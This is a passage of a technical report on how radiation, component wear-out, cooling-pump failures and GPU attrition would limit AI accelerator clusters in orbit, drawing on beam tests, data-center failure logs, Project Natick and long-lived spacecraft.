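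After 10,000 rad, the formula gives a shift of 1.5 millivolts for a layer 2 nanometers thick and 33 volts for one 300 nanometers thick. Real shifts are much smaller because most of the charges recombine or escape, but even 5 percent of 33 volts is 1.65 volts, which is more than an accelerator's logic runs on. The gate insulation in modern logic is only a few nanometers thick. The thicker layers lie between transistors and in circuits that handle higher voltages, such as voltage regulators and parts of memory chips, so those areas tend to fail first.

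A proton or neutron can also knock a silicon atom out of its place in the crystal. The resulting defects trap passing electrons. The trapping matters most in parts where electrons cross a lot of crystal, such as solar cells and the lasers and light detectors in optical links. In a logic transistor, the path is so short that few electrons hit a defect.

Displaced atoms matter little for logic, as tests for a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory, show. *Irradiation Studies and Design Optimization of the ATLAS Tile Calorimeter* (2026) reports that commercial programmable chips withstood 14 trillion neutrons per square centimeter. By Google's conversion, a chip in the company's planned orbit would receive about 1.2 billion protons per square centimeter a year. Even if each proton did twice as much damage as a neutron, the chip would take more than 5,000 years to accumulate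 as much damage as in the test. The tested chips also survived an ionizing dose of 10,800 rad.

### Google's dose results

In Google's proton test, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was more sensitive to dose than the processor. HBM stress tests began to show irregularities after 2,000 rad. The arithmetic tests and complete AI models still ran correctly at 15,000 rad, the highest dose tested, which only one chip received. The team saw no permanent failure it could attribute to dose.

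The table converts these doses into years at three of the yearly rates given earlier.

| Orbit | Rad per year | Time to 2,000 rad | Time to 15,000 rad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 km, behind 10 mm of aluminum | 150 | 13 years | 100 years |
| 1,600 km, behind 20 mm of water and aluminum | 1,000 | 2 years | 15 years |
| Geostationary, behind 5 mm of aluminum | 4,000 | 6 months | 4 years |

Bargatin and colleagues, whose tethered computers would orbit at 1,600 km, emphasize the 15 years. They also cite NASA studies in which commercial GPUs suffered no permanent failure at up to 6,000 rad, more than their computers would receive in a five-year mission. But the computers would pass the HBM threshold after two years and receive 2.5 times that dose by the end of the mission. The memory irregularities may be harmless or easy to work around, for example by refreshing the memory more often, but nobody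 has shown this.

The periods in the table are not chip lifetimes, because the test ended at 15,000 rad with the chip still working. One surviving chip is also weak evidence about the others. Even if 95 percent of such chips failed before that dose, a randomly chosen chip would have a 5 percent chance of surviving it. To show with 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent survive that dose, engineers would have to test 29 chips without a failure.

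The speed of the test also affects the result. At the beam's highest setting, a chip receives 15,000 rad in 15 minutes instead of a century. Some trapped charge escapes over months and years, so a chip may last longer in orbit than in the beam. Other damage develops slowly, and some voltage regulators degrade more when the same dose arrives at a low rate. A fast test can therefore underestimate the radiation tolerance of the processor and overestimate that of its power supply.

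A complete computer can also fail before its main chip does. *Single Event Effects and Total Ionizing Dose Radiation Testing of NVIDIA Jetson* gives initial results for the Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and vehicles. The module operated only up to 19,000 rad. The test team expected regulators and memory to be more sensitive than the main chip. The team tested the whole module because some manufacturers sell only complete boards.

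### Latch-up and current limits

The silicon layers in neighboring transistors on a chip also form two unintended transistors, each of which can switch the other on. If a particle triggers one of them, both stay on and short-circuit the power supply. *AstroPix* (2025), a paper on a gamma-ray sensor for satellites, classes this runaway power draw as catastrophic. The current continues until something cuts the power, and it can melt the chip's wiring. Even a chip that recovers may have a partly melted wire that breaks later.

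The usual protection is a circuit that cuts the power if the current exceeds a limit. In *GIGAPYX sensor performance in space environments* (2025), engineers used a Thales system of this kind to protect an image sensor during a test. The system monitored several supply lines separately.

Monitoring the current on separate supply lines is essential for an accelerator. If the processor draws 1,000 amperes at one volt, a latch-up that adds one ampere raises the total by only 0.1 percent, far less than the normal variation as the workload changes. On a small supply line that normally carries half an ampere, the same fault triples the current. Latch-up requires roughly a volt to persist, so it is unlikely in the newest low-voltage logic, but memory and input circuits often run at higher voltages.

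### What a proton beam misses

Engineers rate a particle by its linear energy transfer (LET), the energy it deposits per unit of distance divided by the density of the material, usually given in MeV·cm²/mg. A 50 MeV proton has an LET of about 0.01 in silicon. When a proton breaks up a silicon nucleus, the fragments can have LETs up to about 15, but most stop within a few micrometers. A cosmic-ray iron nucleus can have an LET of nearly 30 and cross the whole chip, so it can cause a latch-up or burnout in a part that survived a proton beam.

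NASA's Johnson Space Center tests electronics for the International Space Station with 200 MeV protons. According to *Compendium of Single Event Effects Test Results*, this exposes most known failures that would occur, on average, within ten years in low Earth orbit. For missions farther out, NASA also requires tests with heavy ions, which are atomic nuclei heavier than helium. A large cluster may need heavy-ion tests even in low Earth orbit. If the proton tests miss a fault that would destroy a given accelerator once in 30 years on average, the reference cluster would lose about 33 accelerators to it in the first year.

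The best-documented heavy-ion tests of AI chips involve the small SAKURA accelerators from the Japanese company EdgeCortix. Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues (2024), in *EdgeCortix SAKURA-I Machine-Learning, PCIe Accelerator SEE Proton Test*, exposed the first model to 200 MeV protons and saw no destructive effects, but the NASA-led team wrote that a "true survival test" would still need heavy ions.

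*EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Machine-Learning Accelerator SEE Heavy Ion Test Report* (Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test of the next model at Texas A&M University. Engineers opened the package and thinned the silicon to 100 micrometers so the ions could reach the circuits. The chip then ran two image-recognition models while the beam delivered ions with LETs of up to 40.9. At more than 10 million ions per square centimeter, the engineers saw no latch-up or permanent damage, and the chip worked normally afterward. But temporary faults were common during the test, and many required a restart. According to the report's model, direct ion strikes, which a proton test largely misses, would cause 98 percent of these interruptions in geostationary orbit.

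The beam test is strong evidence that SAKURA-II's processor resists latch-up at room temperature. The exposure was far greater than a chip would receive from the particles in the beam in a century. But latch-up becomes more likely as a chip heats up, and the beam did not hit the external memory. SAKURA-II also uses only 8 watts, so the results may not apply to a large accelerator with HBM in the same package.

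Other chips have gone through harsher tests. In *Heavy Ion Test Report for the AD9213*, Decker describes a fast signal converter that survived ions with an LET of about 85 at up to 121 °C. He notes that hot tests are difficult because the chip sheds heat through its lid, which engineers have to remove to let the ions in. Such tests are much harder with an AI accelerator that uses 1,000 watts.

HBM is also hard to test with ion beams. *Compendium of Current Single Event Effects Results* lists a commonly used beam at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory whose xenon ions, with an LET of 58.8, travel only 90 micrometers in silicon. An HBM stack is roughly 700 micrometers tall, so these ions would stop in the first few layers, whereas a cosmic ray can pass through all of them. Testing the whole stack requires one of the few accelerators that produce ions of much higher energy.

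Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Jetson in Lunar Orbit Signals Commercial GPUs Are Ready for Spaceflight* says that researchers in Barcelona, working with the European Space Agency, tested two small Jetson modules at GANIL, a French heavy-ion accelerator. They reportedly saw no destructive latch-up, and the newer module corrected about 80 percent of the errors itself. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *NVIDIA’s Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a stronger claim about another product for robots, telling an audience that "Thor is radiation approved." That phrase has no standard technical meaning, so the claim is hard to assess without the dose and LET of the test.

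Move the Needle's *Indiana University and imec to test chips for space radiation* (2026) reports that the Belgian research center imec will supply advanced devices to Indiana University for radiation tests. The partners plan to share their findings, which may provide more data on the newest chips.

### Power converters

The transistors in power converters block far higher voltages than those in a processor. When a heavy ion passes through one that is switched off, it leaves a conducting track, and the current can grow until the silicon melts, which is called burnout. In a gate rupture, the ion's charge collects under the gate until the electric field punctures the insulator. Both happen too quickly for a current monitor to prevent, although a fuse can keep the failed converter from short-circuiting the rest of the satellite.

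The main defense is derating, or running a part well below its rated limit. Engineers expose samples to heavy ions at increasing voltages until the samples fail. A common rule is to use no more than 75 percent of the highest voltage the samples survived. For example, if a transistor rated for 200 volts survives only up to 120 volts under heavy ions, it should run at no more than 90 volts.

Derating makes it hard to reuse power supplies from data centers, some of which now distribute electricity at 800 volts. Converters for such voltages often use silicon carbide transistors, which have burned out in ion beams at less than half their rated voltage. Manufacturers sell power transistors hardened against ions, and NASA has tested one from Microchip at the Berkeley laboratory. Even so, a designer may still have to distribute power at a lower voltage.

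Lower voltage requires more current and thicker cables. A 120-kilowatt satellite needs 150 amperes at 800 volts and 1,200 amperes at 100 volts. To keep wiring losses the same, the 100-volt satellite needs conductors with 64 times the cross-section. Splitting the cluster into small units shortens the cables and reduces the extra conductor needed.

### How engineers harden chips

Hardened chips can use silicon-on-insulator wafers, in which the transistors sit in a thin layer of silicon on top of an oxide. Because the layer is thin, a passing particle frees less charge where a transistor can collect it. With full insulation between neighboring transistors, latch-up can't occur. The buried oxide can trap charge, so designers also have to test these chips for the effects of radiation dose.

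Silicon on insulator doesn't prevent bit flips. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which presents an AI accelerator with built-in redundancy, cites a rate of 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ flips per bit per day for commercial silicon-on-insulator memory in geostationary orbit. At that rate, a chip with 20 megabytes of this memory would have about three flips every four days.

Designers can also change the circuits by enlarging transistors, surrounding them with guard rings that drain stray charge, separating them with deep trenches, and making three copies of the most important circuits. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 lists these methods in *太空级AI芯片价格是消费级4000倍* (2026) and says the resulting chip needs three to five times as many transistors for the same computing power.

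Packaging offers some protection against radiation dose. A tantalum lid stops particles in much less space than an aluminum one, since 1 millimeter of tantalum has the same mass as 6 millimeters of aluminum. A lid weighing a few grams can protect one sensitive chip, but it also makes the chip harder to cool.

According to 虎嗅网, a hardened chip takes three to five years to design, and radiation testing accounts for 40 to 60 percent of its cost. The site says an AI chip for space costs 4,000 times as much as an ordinary one, but the prices it quotes, $200,000 to $800,000 against $20 to $50, imply anything from 4,000 to 40,000 times. It gives no source for these prices, and its ordinary chip is for a phone rather than a data center. Military Embedded Systems' *COTS edge AI accelerators* (2026) says more cautiously that hardened processors have often cost orders of magnitude more than commercial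 ones.

### The performance gap

The RAD750, a hardened processor from the defense company BAE Systems, runs NASA's Curiosity and Perseverance rovers on Mars. It carries out up to about 400 million instructions a second on 5 watts and tolerates at least 200,000 rad. Its basic design dates from the 1990s.

NASA's High-Performance Spaceflight Computing (HPSC) processor is a hardened chip meant to replace such computers. NASA's *Hello Universe* says the chip should offer up to 100 times the computing capacity of current flight computers, and early tests indicate 500 times the performance of the hardened chips now in use. If the comparison is with the RAD750, those multiples would mean 40 to 200 billion instructions a second. The manufacturer, Microchip, advertises a peak of 2 trillion operations a second for AI work, but these are simple operations on 8-bit numbers.

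ExecutiveBiz's *BAE Systems Validates Endura Radiation Resilience* reports that BAE makes its newer processor, Endura, in a 45-nanometer silicon-on-insulator process and has demonstrated it in severe radiation. BAE promotes Endura as smaller, cheaper and lower in power, but those claims don't include how many operations it performs per second or per watt.

Van Berkel estimates that a rack of current accelerators performs about 500,000 trillion operations a second and uses 120 kilowatts. That is about 4.2 trillion operations a second per watt, or 4,200 trillion a second for each 1-kilowatt accelerator in the reference cluster.

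| Processor | Type | Trillion operations per second | Power | Trillion per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD750 | Hardened | 0.0004 (instructions) | 5 W | 0.00008 |
| NASA HPSC | Hardened | 2 (8-bit) | – | – |
| SAKURA-II | Commercial | 60 (8-bit) | 8 W | 7.5 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | Commercial | 275 (8-bit) | 60 W | 4.6 |
| Reference accelerator | Commercial | 4,200 (8- to 16-bit) | 1,000 W, including its share of the rack | 4.2 |

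By these figures, the accelerator is about ten million times as fast as the RAD750 and does about 50,000 times as much per watt. Both ratios are rough, because one RAD750 instruction can handle a 32-bit number or do no arithmetic at all. The figures for the SAKURA-II and Jetson also leave out the surrounding equipment. Nvidia lists 275 trillion operations per second for the Jetson, but about half of these are multiplications by zero that the chip can skip.

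Vendors' performance ratios need the same care. Nvidia says the Rubin GPU in its space module offers up to 25 times the AI computing of an H100 for inference in orbit. Nvidia is probably comparing 4-bit arithmetic on the Rubin with 8-bit on the H100, which would account for a factor of about two in that ratio.

### Many commercial chips or a few hardened ones

Commercial accelerators are far better for running AI models in a well-shielded low orbit. Matching one would take about 2,100 HPSC processors, even at the peak rate. The earlier illustration assumed a hardened accelerator with a tenth of a commercial one's speed, but nobody makes such a chip.

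Without resupply, hardened chips eventually catch up. Suppose an HPSC uses 10 watts, so that 100 of them draw as much power as one accelerator. If 1 percent of the hardened chips and 9 percent of the accelerators fail each year, the hardened fleet overtakes the commercial one after 36 years. By then, each fleet does about 3 percent of the computing that the commercial fleet did at the start. Over its whole life, the commercial fleet would still do more than twice as much computing as the hardened one. The hardened fleet might suit an AI that needed a little computing for a century, provided that its memory and power supplies lasted as long as its processors.

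Those figures assume that chips fail at random, so that spares can make up for the losses. But radiation dose wears out all the chips in a spacecraft together. If chips failed at 15,000 rad on average, with a standard deviation of 3,000 rad, and received 1,000 rad a year, only 2 percent would have failed after nine years, but half would have failed after 15 and 98 percent after 21. Spares in the same box would age too, though usually more slowly while switched off, because without an electric field more of the freed electrons recombine with the positive charges.

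High doses are therefore a stronger reason to use hardened chips than the lack of repair is. Behind 5 mm of aluminum in geostationary orbit, a commercial accelerator would reach 15,000 rad in about four years, while a RAD750 would take at least 50 years to reach its limit. A thicker box around commercial chips is probably still the better choice there. Another few millimeters of aluminum would sharply reduce the dose, but a cut-off operator would have to include it from the start.

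Hardened chips make the most sense for the small amount of computing that keeps the accelerators running, such as the flight computer. Every accelerator on the satellite may be useless without this computer, which can point the solar panels, cut the power to a latched-up accelerator and restart it.

For the AI model itself, an owner who expects no resupply might choose small commercial chips that have done well in radiation tests and don't use HBM. About 30 Jetson AGX Orins would match one reference accelerator, counting only multiplications actually performed, but would use nearly twice the power. Their dose limit in the published test is more than nine times the dose at which Google's HBM began to behave irregularly, and losing one would remove only about a thirtieth as much computing capacity as losing the accelerator. But they exchange data much more slowly, so they would suit inference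 with modest models better than training.

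## Failures that have nothing to do with radiation

Accelerators also fail in data centers on the ground, where radiation does little harm. Wires inside the chips break down, solder cracks, and pumps wear out. The same will happen in orbit. In a well-shielded cluster near Earth, these failures will probably disable more accelerators than radiation does.

### How electronics wear out

The finest wires inside a chip are less than a ten-thousandth of a millimeter wide, and they carry very large currents for their size. The moving electrons push metal atoms along with them, an effect called electromigration. After years, a wire can break where atoms have left, or touch a neighboring wire where they have piled up.

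Atoms move more easily in hot metal. The Arrhenius relation describes how temperature speeds up electromigration and many other kinds of wear:

rate ∝ e^(−E/kT)

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins, *k* is Boltzmann's constant (8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and *E* is the activation energy, the energy an atom needs to move. With a typical *E* of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 85 °C wears 3.8 times as fast as one at 65 °C.

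Solder suffers from changes in temperature. Silicon expands by about 3 millionths of its length per degree and a circuit board by about 15 millionths, so heating and cooling strain the joints that connect them. The Coffin–Manson relation gives the number of cycles *N* before a joint cracks:

N = C(ΔT)^(−m)

The number of temperature swings a joint survives is roughly *N* = *C*(ΔT)^(−*m*), where ΔT is the size of the swing, *C* depends on the joint, and *m* is about 2 for solder. If a solder joint survives 3,000 swings of 100 °C in a laboratory, it should survive 25 times as many swings of 20 °C, or 75,000. A satellite that enters the Earth's shadow 15 times a day would reach that number in about 14 years.

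A dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of those shadows, so most temperature swings there come from the computing. In a training run, thousands of GPUs can stop work at the same moment to save a checkpoint. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 GPUs, such pauses changed the data center's power draw by tens of megawatts. A steady workload would put less stress on the solder.

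Capacitors, which smooth the supply voltage, also age. Electrolytic capacitors contain a liquid that slowly escapes through the seal, and a common rule is that their life halves with every 10 °C rise in temperature. A capacitor rated for 5,000 hours at 105 °C should therefore last about nine years at 65 °C. Ceramic and solid tantalum capacitors have no liquid to lose, but they can crack or short-circuit.

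Tin plating can grow hair-thin metal crystals, called whiskers, up to several millimeters long. Manufacturers used to suppress them by adding lead, which EU law has restricted in most electronics since 2006. On the ground, a whisker that touches two contacts often melts and breaks the connection, but in a vacuum the vaporized metal can sustain an arc that destroys the circuit. Whiskers short-circuited the main control processor of the communications satellite Galaxy IV in 1998, according to its manufacturer.

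A vacuum also draws vapor out of plastics, glues and thermal paste, which is called outgassing. Paste between a chip and its cold plate can dry out and conduct less heat, and the vapor can condense on the lenses of laser links. In the standard test, a sample spends 24 hours in a vacuum at 125 °C. It passes if it loses no more than 1 percent of its mass and no more than 0.1 percent condenses on a cool plate nearby. Many of the smaller parts on commercial boards rely on moving air for cooling, so in orbit each of them needs a solid path to conduct its heat away.

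### Pumps and seals

Pump bearings wear down, rubber seals harden and shrink, and loose particles clog the narrow channels of cold plates. Small leaks matter more when no one can top up the coolant. A loop that leaks one gram a day uses up a 2.5 kg coolant reserve in about seven years.

The International Space Station has two main external loops that pump ammonia through radiators. On 31 July 2010 the pump in one loop failed, and the station lost half of its external cooling. The crew shut down equipment to reduce the heat, and two astronauts needed three spacewalks to install a spare pump already on board. In December 2013 a valve inside the replacement unit failed, and astronauts replaced that unit in two more spacewalks. Each unit had been in regular service for less than four years.

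NASA had started both loops in December 2006, so the two failures came in about 14 years of combined operation, or one every seven years per loop. Two failures are too few to give a precise rate, and ending the count on the day of the second overstates it. Newer pumps may also last longer. But the station's pumps were expensive and built for space, and they still needed spares and people to install them.

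### How often accelerators fail on Earth

Meta logged 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training. It attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). At that rate, there would be about 1,490 GPU and memory faults a year, or 9.1 for every 100 GPUs. Forethought based its assumption of 9 percent attrition a year on this log.

The percentages in Meta's log imply 126 faulty GPUs instead of 148, which would lower the rate to 8.2 percent. Forethought also describes all 419 interruptions as hardware failures, but Meta attributed only about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

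A newer log from Meta shows fewer failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server has eight GPUs, faults in GPU computing circuits and HBM come to about 3 per 100 GPUs a year. Meta had fixed specific faults and removed malfunctioning GPUs quickly. Early removal also keeps some failures out of the log, because a GPU removed before it stops the job causes no interruption. The same team expects a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, which implies nearly three times as many interruptions per GPU as the log shows.

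Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes a longer record, from 19,319 GPUs in Titan, a retired US supercomputer. The first failure was a loss of contact with the host processor for 1,127 of these GPUs and an uncorrectable memory error for 3,093.

| Fleet | What the log counts | Events per 100 accelerators per year |
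|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | All unexpected interruptions | 17 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Faulty GPUs and HBM | 9 |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | All unexpected interruptions | 10 |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | Faulty GPU computing circuits and HBM | 3 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | All recorded failures | 22 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | GPUs that lost contact with their host | 3 |
| Titan | First failure of either type | 4 |

Lablup's lower figure is based on only two events. The Titan figure assumes every GPU ran for six years, but some ran for less, so the true rate was higher.

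IBM's failure rate may be similar to Meta's, although its figures look much worse. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in IBM's AI clusters and reports that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. These percentages probably refer to servers. If each failure involved one accelerator in a server of eight, the yearly rate would be about 3 to 7.5 failures per 100 accelerators.

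Failure rates also change as hardware ages. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of newly introduced accelerators. From March to July, the longest failure-free run of a job using 1,440 to 2,048 of them rose from 24 to 80 hours, as software got better at finding faulty servers and excluding them before jobs began. A satellite builder could similarly find and remove many weak parts by running the hardware for weeks before launch.

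A bad batch of hardware can cause failures later in its life. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) notes that, in more than six years of Titan records, the older batch of GPUs had many more failures than the newer one. Engineers traced many of these failures to a resistor corroded by sulfur in the air, a fault that a vacuum would have prevented. GPUs at the top of Titan's cabinets, where the cooling air was warmest, also failed sooner than those at the bottom, and heat would remain a problem in a vacuum.

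### Restarts and dead parts

The logs mostly count interruptions, and an accelerator that interrupts a job is often not dead. Lablup sorts its 17 failures by type and lists Nvidia's recommended response to each error code:

| Failure | Number | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the links between GPUs | 5 | Reset the GPU |
| Memory error confined to one program | 2 | Restart the program |
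| GPU lost contact with its host | 2 | Reboot the server |
| GPU's control processor stopped responding | 1 | Reset the GPU |
| Server unreachable | 2 | – |
| Other, such as slow running | 5 | – |

Software can carry out all the listed responses in orbit as well as on the ground, but they do not always cure the fault. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, which suggests that the same machines kept having faults. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to only seven servers. In such cases, counting each interruption as a dead accelerator would greatly overstate the losses.

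*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of errors on Delta, a supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. Errors in the links between GPUs occurred every 6.9 hours on average, which is more than one per GPU per year, but a reset or reboot clears them. Each server was available 99.5 percent of the time, so temporary faults reduced Delta's capacity only slightly. One reboot did take 23 hours, because the server first had to finish other jobs. A cluster in orbit could tolerate the same downtime, but permanent losses are worse because they accumulate.

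Meta separately tracks training failures, unplanned downtime and hardware swaps for its newer AMD accelerators, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). Only the swaps come close to measuring attrition, but they include accelerators that could still do some work.

Nvidia's recent GPUs have spare rows of memory to replace rows that fail. Delta's engineers replace a GPU that repeatedly runs out of spares. But the A100 and H100 can also mark a bad memory address as unusable, so an operator could keep such a GPU running in orbit with slightly less memory.

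Chips that make occasional mistakes could also stay in use. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) lists aging silicon among the causes of silent data corruption. Google's Ironwood TPU repeats a random sample of its calculations during idle moments, which has exposed defective units that all other tests missed. Google disconnects these units at once and repairs them later. An operator who can't reach the hardware could instead give them work whose results are easy to check.

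Other faults, such as link errors caused by a bad connector or a badly installed board, would be more serious in orbit than on the ground. The attrition rate in orbit has to include every fault that only a person could fix, however simple the repair.

Diagnosis needs people much less than repair does. Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times during the 54 days of Llama 3 training, because software handled the other interruptions. Some faults are still hard to locate. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes jobs that hang, slow down or drift off course without a clear error message. An AI that could investigate its own hardware would have an advantage in finding these faults, but it would still need working spares to replace the failed parts.

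### A sealed data center on the seabed

In Project Natick, Microsoft ran servers without maintenance on the seabed. In 2018 it lowered a steel cylinder containing dry nitrogen and 12 racks of ordinary servers to a depth of about 35 meters off Scotland's Orkney Islands. Seawater flowing through radiators at the back of the racks carried the heat away. Nobody opened the cylinder until Microsoft raised it in 2020, just over two years later.

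Six of 855 servers failed underwater, compared with eight of 135 in a control group on land, or about 0.3 percent a year against 2.9 percent. If location made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 6,000 trials. But with so few failures, the true failure rate on land could be anywhere from 3 to 24 times the rate underwater.

Microsoft suspected that the difference arose because nitrogen is less corrosive than air containing oxygen and moisture, and because no one was there to bump the equipment. The water also kept the temperature low and steady. All these conditions changed together, so the trial cannot show how much each one helped.

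An orbital computer would also be free of oxygen, moisture and mishandling by technicians, so it might keep part of the benefit. But it would have no cold seawater to cool it, and its chips would probably run hotter because a radiator in space has to be warm to shed much heat. A designer could put the boards in a sealed box of nitrogen, but the gas would need fans to circulate it, and a leak would stop the cooling.

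Natick's servers were also very different from AI hardware. The whole cylinder used up to about 240 kilowatts, or less than 300 watts per server, while a single modern accelerator can use 1,000. A two-year trial with low-power servers is not enough evidence to plan on accelerators benefiting as much as those servers did. If they did, attrition would fall from 9 to about 1.1 percent a year, and 80 percent would still work after 20 years.

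### What 9 percent a year leaves out

At a 9 percent annual failure rate, 62 percent of accelerators still work after five years, 39 percent after ten and 15 percent after 20. That rate covers faulty GPUs and HBM but not the equipment around them. In the Llama 3 log, network cards, drives, power supplies and other server parts caused 21 interruptions, which corresponds to about 7 percent of servers a year. If each of these faults permanently disabled a server with eight GPUs, total attrition would rise from 9 to about 15 percent a year, and only 19 percent of the GPUs would work after ten years instead of 39. The true increase is smaller because some of the faults were surely temporary or affected parts with a backup. Jouppi and colleagues also identify host processors as the main threat to the availability of Google's machines, in which each host serves four TPUs.

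Network switches are more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's finding that 0.051 percent of the switches connecting its servers crash or develop critical errors each month, or about 0.6 percent a year. Alibaba connects each server to two switches so the server can keep working when one switch fails.

Cooling pumps could matter far more. The next table applies different attrition rates to the reference cluster of 1,000 accelerators. In the rows with pumps, each group of accelerators depends on a cooling loop whose pump fails at random about once in seven years, as on the space station. If there is a second pump, it starts only after the first fails and does not age before then. The chance that such a pair still provides cooling after *t* years is e^(−t/7)(1 + t/7).

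| Accelerator attrition per year | Cooling | Working after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Never fails | 859 | 737 | 544 |
| 9% | Never fails | 624 | 389 | 152 |
| 20% | Never fails | 328 | 107 | 12 |
| 3% | Two pumps per loop | 721 | 429 | 120 |
| 9% | Two pumps per loop | 524 | 227 | 34 |
| 9% | One pump per loop | 305 | 93 | 9 |

The 3 percent annual rate matches Meta's newer log for GPU and HBM faults. The 20 percent rate is pessimistic, since attrition would be only about 17 percent even if every interruption in the Llama 3 log had permanently disabled a GPU. The difference between these rates is very large after 20 years, but cooling matters almost as much. At year 20, more accelerators still work with a 9 percent annual failure rate and perfect cooling than with a 3 percent rate and two pumps per loop. This strengthens the case for heat pipes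 over pumped loops.

A power bus is the set of conductors that feeds a whole satellite, so its failure also disables many working chips at once. If the reference cluster is spread over eight satellites, each carries 125 accelerators. Losing one satellite's bus at the start removes as many accelerators as 17 months of individual failures at 9 percent a year. Separate buses with their own fuses would limit the damage but would require extra wiring and converters.

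All these figures assume a constant failure rate, but there is little evidence for one beyond the first several years. Google, for example, assumes a six-year life when calculating its TPUs' carbon footprint. If attrition stayed at 9 percent a year for six years and wear then raised it to 20 percent, only 233 accelerators would still work after ten years and 25 after 20, even with perfect cooling.

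## What long-lived spacecraft show about running without maintenance

Some spacecraft have worked for decades without anyone touching them after launch. But they had a lot of help from engineers on the ground, who diagnosed their faults, switched them to backup parts and rewrote their software.

### Four long missions

NASA launched the two Voyager probes in 1977, and both still send data from interstellar space. Their electricity comes from the heat of decaying plutonium. *Voyager Interstellar Mission* (Matsumoto, 2016) gives their output as 252 and 254 watts, falling by about 4 watts a year. At that rate, each should now have a little over 210 watts.

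The Voyagers have used up many of their spares. By 2016, both were steering entirely on backup thrusters. Voyager 1 had also switched to its backup oscillator and, in 2002, to a backup position-sensing system (JPL, *Record Set for Most-Distant Spacecraft Maintenance*, 2002). Voyager 2 lost one of its two radio receivers in 1978, and a capacitor failed in the other. The remaining receiver picks up only a narrow band of frequencies that drifts with temperature, so engineers have since had to work out which frequency to transmit on.

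In November 2023 a memory chip failed in the Voyager 1 computer that prepares data for transmission. No single free block of memory could hold the lost code, so engineers split it up, stored the pieces in different places and corrected every reference to them (NASA, 2024). Sending a command and receiving the reply took 45 hours, and the probe sent no usable data for five months.

Landsat 5, a satellite that photographed the Earth's surface, was designed to last three years and lasted 29, from 1984 to 2013. ESA's *Landsat-4 and Landsat-5 Overview* lists a 1,430-watt solar array for its twin, Landsat 4. In 2005 both motors that turned Landsat 5's array toward the Sun failed. *Historic Landsat 5 Mission Ends* (Riebeek, 2013) explains that engineers kept the batteries charged by tilting the whole satellite toward the Sun near the start and end of each daylight pass. When the last data link for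 the main instrument failed, they turned on an older instrument that had its own working link and had been off for about 17 years. The mission ended after a gyroscope failure left no spare.

The GPS satellite SVN-23 launched in November 1990 with about 700 watts of power and a design life of 7.5 years. Within weeks, one of the two drives for its solar panels failed. Domingo (2016), in *2 SOPS bids farewell to miracle satellite*, reports that crews turned the panels by ground command twice per orbit for 14 years, or about 20,000 times. The satellite then tracked the Sun automatically on its second drive until it retired in 2016.

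Some of those 14 years of work may have been unnecessary. Domingo says the satellite returned to automatic tracking because of a decision in 2005, but the U.S. Air Force's *GPS satellite achieves 20 years in orbit* (2010) reports that crews tried it after about three years in standby. In Inside GNSS's *Air Force Disposes of Long-Serving GPS IIA Satellite*, a former program manager says a crew had enabled the function and nobody noticed for months that it was working.

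NASA's Curiosity rover landed on Mars in August 2012 with a generator of about 110 watts and two identical computers. Engineers switched to the second computer in 2013 because of a memory fault in the first, and switched back in 2018 when the second developed memory trouble. After a drill motor failed in 2016, they spent more than a year working out how to push the drill into the rock with the rover's arm instead.

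### Survivors and averages

Famous old spacecraft are a biased sample, because people write about the ones that survived. Suppose 100 satellites each have a 10 percent chance of failing every year. About half will fail within seven years, but about five should still be working after 29 years, which is how long Landsat 5 lasted. An engineer who studied only those five would badly overestimate how long such satellites last.

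The sister satellites of Landsat 5 and SVN-23 had more trouble. According to NASA, Landsat 4 lost two solar panels and both of its direct transmitters within a year of launch. Engineers fixed Landsat 4's power-system fault on Landsat 5 before Landsat 5 launched. SVN-28, a GPS satellite of the same type as SVN-23, lost its navigation equipment after four and a half years.

Both Voyagers have survived, and their design explains this better than luck does. If each had a 5 percent chance of failing every year, the chance that both would last 49 years would be less than 1 percent. NASA quotes project manager Suzanne Dodd as saying that Voyager "was designed with nearly everything redundant", and she counts the second spacecraft as a redundancy too.

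Statistics on whole fleets avoid much of this bias. The best-known survey, which Jean-François Castet and Joseph Saleh published in 2009, covers 1,584 satellites launched between 1990 and 2008. They fitted the fraction still working after *t* years with a Weibull curve:

R(t) = e^(−(t/θ)^β)

Here θ is 2,607 years and β is 0.452. The failure rate falls with age because β is below 1. It would be constant if β were 1.

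| Age in years | Still working | Chance of failing in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 97.2% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 94.3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 92.2% | 0.4% |
| 15 | 90.7% | 0.3% |

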